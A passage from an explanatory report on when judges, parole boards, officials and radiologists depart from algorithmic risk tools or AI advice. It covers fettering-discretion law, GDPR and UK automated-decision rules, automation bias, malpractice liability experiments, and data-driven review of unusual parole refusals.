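Departures are harder to assess when judges may consider more than risk, as with Virginia's sentencing tool. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges departed in favour of defendants who had a job or were married, and that their departures also depended on age. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, strict use of the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, but many people also consider them less to blame. So a judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the tool implies may still fully accept its forecast.

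The same judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool implied, a difference that no lawful aim explains. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool every time would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so their estimate has the same weakness as the shortcut described earlier.

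For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. For example, a judge might cite a high score to justify detaining one defendant, then ignore a low score when detaining the next. Each decision could look acceptable by itself, so a reviewer would have to read both to notice the pattern.

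### From a judge's record to a single decision

If a judge's past departures have usually been worse than the tool's recommendations, that is some evidence about the departure under review, but the judge's reasons for it may be much stronger evidence.

Suppose a judge is right in 20 per cent of the cases where they detain someone against the tool's advice. In 60 per cent of the right departures and 15 per cent of the wrong ones, the judge cites a specific, checkable fact that the tool left out. When the judge cites such a fact, the odds that the departure is right rise from 20:80 to 80:80, or a 50 per cent chance. Otherwise the chance falls to about 11 per cent. For a colleague who is right 40 per cent of the time, and whose reasons are equally informative, citing such a fact would raise the chance to 73 per cent. In this example, whether the judge cites such a fact matters more than which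 of the two judges made the decision.

Nobody has figures like these for real judges. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of the 62 judges did worse than the tool, but they generally could not reliably identify which ones, because each judge had too few cases. They did find that judges' performance persisted. When they used the first half of a judge's cases to predict performance in the second, a judge predicted to be one point worse than the tool was on average about 0.7 points worse. A judge's record can therefore help forecast the next few hundred decisions, but it reveals little about any single decision.

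The effects are also small relative to the number of cases. The worse group of judges raised misconduct by about 3.5 percentage points, or three to four more cases per 100 people released than under the tool. A reviewer who called a release by one of these judges a mistake because of the judge's record would usually be wrong.

The number of departures is an even poorer guide, because the better and worse judges departed equally often. A reviewer also shouldn't distrust a judge for having been a police officer, even though former officers did worse on average. Judges object when a tool treats a defendant as the average of a group, and they could fairly object to being treated that way themselves.

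English courts defer to parole panels as experts in risk, and a poor record bears more directly on that deference. If researchers showed that panels like Reed's regularly did worse than the score they rejected, a court would have less reason to assume that an unexplained refusal rested on expertise.

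## Must a lawful decision leave room to depart from the tool?

In England, a parole board would probably act unlawfully if it resolved always to follow a tool's score, because officials to whom Parliament has given discretion must stay open to using it. This is probably true even if the board has learned that its departures usually made matters worse, and that following the score every time would improve its decisions on average.

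### The rule against fettering

The leading case concerns a 1966 Act that allowed the Board of Trade to pay grants towards new industrial plant. The Board had a rule against paying grants on items costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, argued that a body with a discretion may not tie itself to such a rule.

Lord Reid rejected that argument in the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970, reported 1971). He said that a ministry handling many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. He had no objection to this, provided the ministry is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It need not hold an oral hearing. The company lost on this point because the officials had carefully considered everything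 it told them.

Suppose a parole panel refuses everyone who scores above 7 out of 10. One prisoner scored 9 but has since had a stroke and cannot walk unaided. The panel fetters its discretion if it leaves his medical report unread and tells him that it never releases anyone above 7. It can refuse him without fettering its discretion if it reads the report and concludes that he could still direct other people's crimes.

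Most prisoners have nothing so unusual to raise, and *British Oxygen* lets the panel decide ordinary cases almost automatically. Williams notes that some English judges have allowed a fairly automatic use of policy, while others have wanted the policy to play a smaller part. Systems that councils use to allocate disability support survived legal challenge largely because their results were "only a starting point".

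Listening properly can be harder when the rule is a tool. Anyone can see that the £25 rule depends only on price, but a panel that has bought a tool may not know which facts the tool uses, so it can't tell whether a prisoner is saying something new. Sales suggests that relying on automated advice could be lawful if the official exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all the relevant data. Sales doubts that current AI is suited to some judgements at all, such as whether someone is a "danger to the community".

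The law can also require officials to follow a policy. As Sales explains, the UK Supreme Court has held that a person is sometimes entitled to a decision under the policy the state has adopted. If a ministry announced that it would normally follow a tool, an official who departed from it on a whim might therefore act unlawfully too.

### Power, willingness and actual departures

People who say that an official must be "free to depart" from the tool's recommendation may mean that both the law and the software must allow the official to reach a different result. They may mean that the official must be willing to depart when they find a good enough reason. Or they may mean that the official must actually depart now and then.

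An official may have the power to depart from the tool but be unwilling to. A Nevada referee who expects an investigation after every disagreement, for example, may have full authority to rewrite a draft but never seriously consider doing so. An official can also be willing to depart but never do so, because the tool is excellent and no good reason has come up. And an official who rejects every twentieth recommendation to look independent departs regularly without considering any of the recommendations.

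The rule against fettering requires that an official have the power to depart from the tool's recommendation and be willing to do so. It doesn't require any actual departures, although a reviewer may treat their absence as evidence that the official was never willing.

### Risk scores at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS scores, and it allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, with limits. According to Williams, a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. It also may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

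Wisconsin requires judges to do more than stay open to departing from the score. Even a judge who looks hard for a reason to reject the score, finds none and follows it must have separate grounds for the sentence.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, finds the ruling contradictory. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. But if judges may use scores only for decisions they would have reached anyway, the scores can't improve any decision.

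A score can make a difference even when the sentence has independent support. Suppose the other factors would support either prison or probation, and a low score leads an undecided judge to choose probation. In an ordinary sense, the score has then determined the result, so it is unclear whether *Loomis* allows even this.

### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One of the exceptions covers decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Williams expects public authorities to need this exception, because people can hardly consent freely to a body with power over them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

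The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the rule easily by having a person click "accept" at the end of the process. Green warns that the rule may encourage this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this gap in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

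On this approach, it isn't enough that a bank clerk had the power to lend to her. If clerks almost never use that power, the score in effect determines the outcome. Of all the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to counting departures. Oddly, it makes a very accurate score more likely to count as an automated decision than a poor one, because a sensible lender will rely on it more. The ruling gives applicants rights against the agency that scored them, including a right to information about how the scoring works, but it does not require banks to lend to people with bad scores.

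Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and disregard, override or reverse an output. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but it does not require anyone to override an output.

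The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and policing. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore has to check which timetable applies to the system. A simple points scale may not count as an AI system under the Act.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

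Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an organisation can no longer avoid the rules on such decisions by having someone click "accept" without looking.

However, the law now restricts solely automated decisions less than it did. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act still prohibits some of these decisions, mainly ones that use sensitive data, such as health records, without meeting extra conditions.

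An agency whose staff approve every recommendation without reading it may comply with data protection law if it admits that its decisions are automated and provides the required safeguards. But it may still have fettered its discretion, because the rule against fettering applies however well the agency treats personal data.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making, sets out what a reviewer must do. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

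None of these criteria specifies how often a reviewer should disagree, though the regulator came closer to doing so in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it warned that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, so routine agreement alone was not enough. The regulator also wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, which concerns their willingness to override it more than their power to do so.

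The draft may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed in May 2026 and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. In November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

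The 2025 Act applies a weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An opportunity that nobody ever takes would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Parliament seems to have understood that a person can have the power to depart from a tool without being really involved in the decision, and to have chosen the stricter test of real involvement for everyone else.

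### Why require openness to a worse decision?

Even an official whose departures are usually mistakes must, in law, stay willing to depart.

The conflict between accuracy and the law is smaller than it looks, because the official can require a very good reason before departing from the tool. An official could depart only for facts like Meehl's broken leg, such as the prisoner's stroke. That policy would satisfy *British Oxygen*, and an official who adopted it would follow the tool almost every time and improve on it in the few remaining cases.

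But people make mistakes when they look for exceptions. Suppose one file in 2,000 contains a fact like the stroke, and the official always spots it but also sees an exception that isn't there in one file in 500. Over 2,000 files, the official corrects one error and creates four. At ten minutes a file, the checking takes 333 hours. The official would do better to stop looking. An official who knew this might sensibly want to commit to following the tool, but the rule against fettering forbids it.

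The rule makes more sense as a limit on who may give up the discretion. Parliament gave the official a choice, and removing it changes the scheme for everybody. If officials could remove it privately, applicants would be subject to a rule that no legislature had debated and that they might not know about. This is a good reason to leave the change to Parliament, but until Parliament acts, some people will suffer from mistakes that a binding tool would have prevented.

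Sales also argues that people value being listened to by another human being, and that tools based on past behaviour overlook a person's capacity to change. These reasons support hearing the prisoner out, but it is harder to say whether they justify the four extra errors, since other prisoners may bear them.

### A thousand files and no exception

If a benefits official checks 1,000 of a tool's recommendations over a year and accepts them all, that looks like rubber-stamping. An official who approved every file unread would have the same record. How strongly the record suggests rubber-stamping depends on how often a careful official would also accept all 1,000.

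If a careful official would find a good reason to depart from the tool in a share *e* of files, the chance that they would find none in 1,000 files is (1 − *e*)^1000. The last column below assumes that a reviewer thought rubber-stamping and careful checking equally likely before seeing the record.

| Files with a good reason to depart | Chance that a careful official finds none in 1,000 | Chance that this official is rubber-stamping |
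|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 52% |

A departure rate of zero is almost conclusive evidence if good reasons to depart are common, but nearly useless if they are very rare. The reviewer therefore needs an independent estimate of *e*, perhaps from a second team that re-examines a sample of the files. The rate at which other officials depart is not a reliable estimate, because the bail studies found that many departures are mistakes.

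Sometimes the estimate is easy. Williams reports that when South Wales Police used facial recognition at public events, 208 of its 290 alerts were false. An officer who had agreed with all 290 would almost certainly not have been comparing the faces. When many of a tool's flags for suspicious people are wrong, agreement with every flag is strong evidence that nobody is checking them.

In the benefits case, it would help more to know what the official did with the files. If the official spent 40 hours on them, each file got an average of 2.4 minutes, which is too little for a long one. Notes are good evidence of willingness to depart from the tool if they show that the official rang a claimant about a discrepancy, or read a doctor's letter and explained why it made no difference, even though the result matched the recommendation. It also matters whether any claimant raised something that the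 tool hadn't considered, because if none did, the official had no chance to refuse to listen.

A supervisor could also slip in five test files with obvious exceptions. If a careful official has an 80 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Missing all five would therefore be much stronger evidence than the 1,000 real files, unless good reasons to depart are fairly common.

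Setting a minimum departure rate would be the wrong response. An official who met it by departing from the tool in randomly chosen files would look more independent, but if the tool is usually right, more claimants would get the wrong decision.

Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, expect that over-reliance is most likely to come to light through patterns in the data, since officials will rarely admit to it. But lawyers can use such data only if the government collects them in enough detail and publishes them, which it often doesn't.

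### Automation bias

An official may have the power to depart from a tool's recommendation, intend to use it, and still accept bad advice. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Kazim and Tomlinson trace the idea to research on cockpit crews. A pilot may miss a fault because no alarm sounded, or follow an instruction from the system even though other instruments contradict it.

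People seem most prone to automation bias when they have too much to do or when the output is complicated to check, but having too little to do can also make them inattentive. In a 2012 review of 74 papers, Goddard and colleagues found automation bias in many fields. Green adds that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer may not help, because in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

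There is less evidence about public officials. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments in which 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation of the teachers and a number predicting their performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's number than the person's. Civil servants, tested soon after a Dutch scandal about an algorithm used in childcare benefits, were less likely to follow the algorithm's number.

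These results don't show that the participants used the numbers sensibly. The experiments compared two sources of the same advice, so if participants relied too much on both, the researchers would have found no difference. In one of the experiments, participants also relied more on a low prediction when the teacher had a Moroccan name. An official who did the same might check some people's files carefully and approve other people's refusals with little scrutiny.

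Not everyone who works with a tool defers to it. Many bail judges often reject a tool's advice, and doing so frequently makes their decisions worse.

### Does human oversight give false comfort?

Green uses both kinds of failure to argue against relying on human oversight at all. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies requires, because they accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Governments often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

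Green also thinks the promise of oversight does harm, because it makes poor tools seem acceptable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended its child welfare tool partly by pointing out that staff were free to disagree with it. The Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS but was reassured by judges' discretion. Green says that policymakers who would trust a tool only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

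Judges don't have to accept a human check as a sufficient safeguard. In *Bridges*, a case about facial recognition, South Wales Police pointed out that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. Williams explains that the Court of Appeal held that this did not fulfil the force's duty to find out whether the software was biased, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying others.

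Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. He cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and in the Dane County bail trial, officers made fewer mistakes of some kinds than they would have by following the tool's recommendations. His proposal would let an agency use a tool with human oversight if it first justified the tool in writing, showed evidence that the planned human checks work, and won public approval.

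Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that governments could often do without the human. They find no inherent barrier in American law to fully automated decisions, and they note that correcting one algorithm may be easier than retraining a large workforce. Green could reply that an agency that believes this should openly drop the human check and justify the tool by its record.

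Aziz Huq argues that people are owed a better decision, though not necessarily a human one. This view is compatible with the rule against fettering, which applies because a statute gave a choice to a particular official, not because people have a right to be judged by a human. If Huq is right, though, legislatures have less reason to write such statutes.

### Making the tool binding

Williams notes that a legislature could pass primary legislation requiring officials to rely exclusively on a tool. If a statute ordered release below a certain score, Daniel Reed's panel would have no discretion to fetter.

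Legislators would then have to choose the cutoff and defend it in public, instead of leaving it to whoever wrote the manual. Prisoners would know what to expect. But the panel would have to release Reed even if he said he would break the shopkeeper's jaw again. The statute could include a short list of exceptions for such cases, much as Michigan limits the reasons for refusing parole to a prisoner whom its guidelines favour. It could also make low scores binding and leave the panel free to release people with high ones.

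Even if a tool were binding, data protection law might still require human review on request. In Britain, people subject to a significant automated decision can normally ask for human intervention, and the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that the reviewer must be able to change the result. Unless Parliament made an exception, a binding tool would remove only the routine check before each decision, and people who objected would still reach someone with the power to depart from it. Green worries that many people harmed by a decision under such a system won't know they can ask for a review, or won't have the means to. An agency that adopted such a system would at least have to tell everyone, in plain terms, how to get a human to look at something new.

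## Blame when a departure turns out badly

A reviewer of Daniel Reed's parole refusal has to judge it without knowing whether he would have committed another crime. A jury in a negligence case against a doctor already knows that the patient died or suffered brain damage. An old scan shows the cause, and the jurors must decide whether the doctor should have seen it.

Unlike judicial review, a negligence claim also requires harm. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning without looking at the scan owes no damages if the patient turns out to be healthy. But Reed could win a new hearing because his panel ignored his score, even if the panel was right that he was dangerous.

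### The standard of care

The standard of care is the care and skill that the law expects from a reasonably competent member of a profession in the circumstances. It makes no allowance for a doctor's inexperience. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces the English version to *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient who was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about those precautions at the time, and the patient lost because a responsible body of medical opinion supported what the hospital did. In *Bolitho*, forty years later, the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can find a doctor negligent for doing what many other doctors do.

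American juries usually decide these cases after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent expert whom the court appoints. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe both countries as moving from judging doctors by what is customary to judging them by what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. If a doctor ignores a new tool that few radiologists use, the patient has no ground for complaint under a test of custom, but might have one under a test of reasonableness.

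### A tool's advice as evidence

English courts already deal with doctors who depart from written guidance, such as the guidelines of NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the National Health Service. The doctor needs an explanation for the departure, and a court may infer negligence if there isn't one. Following the guideline is strong evidence of reasonable care, unless the guideline itself was flawed.

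Berz would extend this approach to AI, but only where regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. Otherwise, a doctor wouldn't be negligent merely for rejecting a tool that is more accurate on average. If all three conditions are met, unease about the tool wouldn't be enough to justify rejecting it, and the doctor would need a reason grounded in evidence, for instance that the patient differed from the people the tool was designed for.

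Berz also makes a weaker supporting argument, that a tool may outperform the average doctor without outperforming the doctor the patient is suing. This is true, but it helps only doctors who are better than average. A doctor who reads scans worse than the tool can't use this argument, because the law compares every doctor with the same competent practitioner.

Following the tool isn't a complete defence either. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI wrongly reports that there is no brain tumour. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally be reasonable, but not if the patient's symptoms pointed clearly to a tumour, or if nobody had validated the tool on patients like this one.

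No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a clinician was negligent for rejecting an AI's output. NHS Resolution, which indemnifies the English health service against negligence claims, confirms in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* still apply, and that case law has not yet clarified how they apply to AI. It advises clinicians to document their reasons whether they follow a recommendation or override it. Berz adds that if someone had a duty to keep a record and didn't, a court may draw conclusions against them from its absence.

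The most closely related lawsuits are about relying on a tool. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two American patients who had strokes after sinus surgery guided by TruDi, a navigation system with added AI functions. TruDi's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. A Texas appeals court issued a ruling in the litigation in September 2026, but it only addressed access to documents.

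### What mock jurors decided

With no verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment on radiologists in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 652 American adults a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 others a case about one who missed a cancer. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of their case, which differed only in what they revealed about an AI. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist.

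| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of people who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed. The share fell by 6 points when the AI had missed the bleed too, but that drop may be due to chance, so the AI's error by itself gave the radiologist little or no protection.

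Telling people about the false alarms removed the whole penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case it lowered blame by only 5.6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group. A defence lawyer with good figures on a tool's errors should present them, but can't count on them to sway the jury.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false alarms better than the 1 per cent figure, which makes the AI look very good. Some participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable tool missed it. To judge that, they would also have needed to know what share of scans contain a bleed. If only 1 scan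 in 100 does, a tool that clears every scan without analysing it will also be wrong about 1 per cent of the scans it clears.

Experiments on treatment advice found a similar penalty for departing. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described an AI that recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. American adults rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

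| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose it recommended, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. A doctor who rejected unusual advice in favour of standard care therefore got a slightly lower rating than one who accepted it. When Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023, following the AI's advice raised the rating by only 0.42 points.

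The researchers also surveyed 248 German doctors to see how people more like a court's medical experts would judge. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting a recommendation of standard care as less reasonable (5.31) than accepting it (6.03), so replacing jurors with experts may not remove the penalty.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI checks the mammograms of 100,000 women, of whom 600 have breast cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses a Swedish screening trial that found a similar rate, between 5 and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose the AI flags 90 per cent of the cancers and 9 per cent of the healthy scans, the accuracy that Berz uses to illustrate how doctors misread test results. It will flag 540 women with cancer and 8,946 without, so only about 6 per cent of its flags are right. A juror who hears that the AI "finds 90 per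 cent of cancers" could easily think that a flagged woman has a 90 per cent chance of having cancer.

A radiologist now reads every flagged scan carefully. She dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms (8,051 healthy women) and 10 per cent of the cancers (54 women). Each flag she dismisses has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being right (1 in 150). If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for tests, a recall is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is above about 2 per cent (1 ÷ 51). On these figures she was right to dismiss all 8,105 flags, given what she could see. Yet 54 women have a cancer that the AI flagged and she dismissed, and any of them might sue.

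The jury in such a case knows that the flag was correct, which the radiologist didn't. It still has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. Suppose half of all missed cancers are plain enough for a competent radiologist to see and half are too faint. If the tool flags 90 per cent of the plain ones and 30 per cent of the faint ones, a flag raises the chance that this cancer was plain from 50 to 75 per cent. A tool that raises many false alarms may flag 95 per cent of the plain ones and 80 per cent of the faint ones. Its flag raises the chance only to 54 per cent (95 ÷ 175), so it is very weak evidence of fault.

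Jurors can also make too much of false alarms. In the brain-bleed experiment, half of the AI's flags were correct. The patient had signs of a stroke, and the treating doctor was waiting to give t-PA, a drug that can make a bleed much worse. A 50% chance of a bleed is a very good reason to examine the scan again before anyone gives that drug. Because half the flags were false, the radiologist could reasonably disagree with this one after examining the scan carefully, but not after only a quick glance.

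### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Radiologists are particularly exposed to this hindsight bias because others can look at the scan again. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors can see an abnormality that someone has pointed out, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be forgiven for missing it.

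Radiologists can be blamed for missed findings even when no AI is involved. *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*, in Hindustan Times, reports that an Oregon jury made the award to Wendi Lui's family after finding a radiologist negligent for missing a mass on her annual breast scans two years in a row. The family's lawyers would have had a stronger case if software had flagged the mass both times. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the images.

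The AI, though, marked the tumour before the patient died, using the same image the radiologist had, whereas an expert who circles it afterwards already knows it is there. The flag is therefore fair evidence that the tumour was detectable, at least by software. To find out whether a competent radiologist could have detected it, a court could ask several radiologists who don't know about the lawsuit to review the flagged scan among other flagged scans, most of them false alarms. If six out of ten dismiss the flag, the defendant's mistake was an ordinary one.

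The mock jurors had no such help, and they saw only disagreements in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. They never read about a radiologist who correctly dismissed a false alarm, because that patient would have no reason to sue. They also never read about a radiologist who accepted a false alarm, which can do harm too, since a stroke patient might then go without t-PA. The experiments therefore can't show whether jurors would blame a radiologist who wrongly followed the AI as much as one who wrongly departed from it.

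They also can't show which policy carries less legal risk overall. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk of liability is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of blame if harm occurs, and that their experiment measured only the second. Suppose that rejecting one kind of advice harms 2 patients in 100 and jurors blame the doctor in 73 per cent of those cases, while following it harms 4 in 100 and jurors blame the doctor in 50 per cent. The doctor would lose about 1.5 cases per 100 patients by rejecting the advice and 2 by following it. A doctor with good reason to think the advice is wrong may therefore face less legal risk by rejecting it, even if jurors judge that choice more harshly when harm occurs.

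### Following the tool for protection

Many doctors won't make that calculation. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing will count against them if they prove wrong. Patients then face extra scans and worry.

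The radiologist in the mammogram example should recall only women whose chance of cancer is above 2 per cent. If she dreads a lawsuit as much as another 150 needless recalls, her personal cutoff falls to about 0.5 per cent (1 ÷ 201). The 8,105 women whose flags she would have dismissed all have a higher chance of cancer than that, so she recalls them all to find 54 cancers. Judges who fear blame for releasing someone against a tool's advice have the same kind of personal incentive.

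Radiologists are under pressure mostly to follow the AI's alarms, because accepting an all-clear that proved wrong did little to protect the radiologist from blame in Bernstein's experiment. A radiologist who suspects a bleed on a scan the AI has cleared risks little by asking for another test. Fear of lawsuits therefore leads to more testing whether or not the AI raises an alarm, and gives doctors no reason to trust an all-clear.

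Less is known about how often doctors give in to this pressure. *Radiologist burnout* describes a survey in which more than half of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, found that most doctors said they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if an AI disagreed with them. They may act differently with a flag on the screen.

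An AI tool can mislead radiologists. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of abnormalities without AI, but between 20.7 and 33 per cent when an AI wrongly reported that nothing was there. When the AI wrongly flagged an abnormality, their false alarms rose from 51.4 per cent to at least 80.5 per cent. The study didn't test whether fear of blame was the reason, but a radiologist who follows a tool to avoid blame will also copy its mistakes.

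Having radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag may reduce the pressure. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 people judged the brain-bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided against the radiologist after one reading and 74 of 140 (53 per cent) after two. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

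Participants may have been impressed that the radiologist formed an independent opinion before seeing the flag, or simply that the radiologist looked twice. The experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate the two explanations. A third version, in which both readings came after the flag, would help distinguish them. The difference matters to hospitals because a second reading takes time. If independence is what persuades jurors, a brief note made before the flag appears might protect the radiologist nearly as well as a full second reading.

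## Monitoring departures across many cases

Most of the reviews described so far begin with a complaint. Daniel Reed has to appeal, a prosecutor has to object to a release, or an injured patient has to sue. Complaints are an unreliable way to find bad decisions, because a prisoner with a strong case may have no lawyer. A parole board that keeps its past decisions as data could use a computer to search all of them for the refusals that most deserve review.

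### Picking out unusual refusals

Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose doing this with a model that predicts what the decision-makers will do, rather than what the prisoner will do. A parole board would take these steps:

1. Collect past cases, with the recorded facts about each prisoner and the board's decision.
2. Leave out anything that has no bearing on the merits, such as which commissioner sat, the time of day and the results of the cases just before.
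3. Train a machine-learning model to estimate, from the remaining facts, the probability *p* that the board grants parole.
4. Compare each decision with the prediction. A refusal gets a "degree of error" equal to *p*, and a grant gets 1 − *p*.
5. Send the decisions with the highest degree of error to human reviewers, who decide whether to change them.

Suppose the board releases 85 per cent of prisoners whose files look like Reed's. His refusal has a degree of error of 0.85 and goes near the top of the list. The method can find unusual grants too, so a board that wants to protect prisoners would have to limit the list to refusals.

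The model's inputs should exclude the commissioner's identity. If they showed that Reed had drawn the board's harshest member, the model would predict a refusal, and the actual refusal would look normal. Without that fact, the prediction averages over harsh and lenient members and over their good and bad days.

The approach also avoids the problem of missing outcomes in bail studies, because the board's decision is on record even for prisoners it refused.

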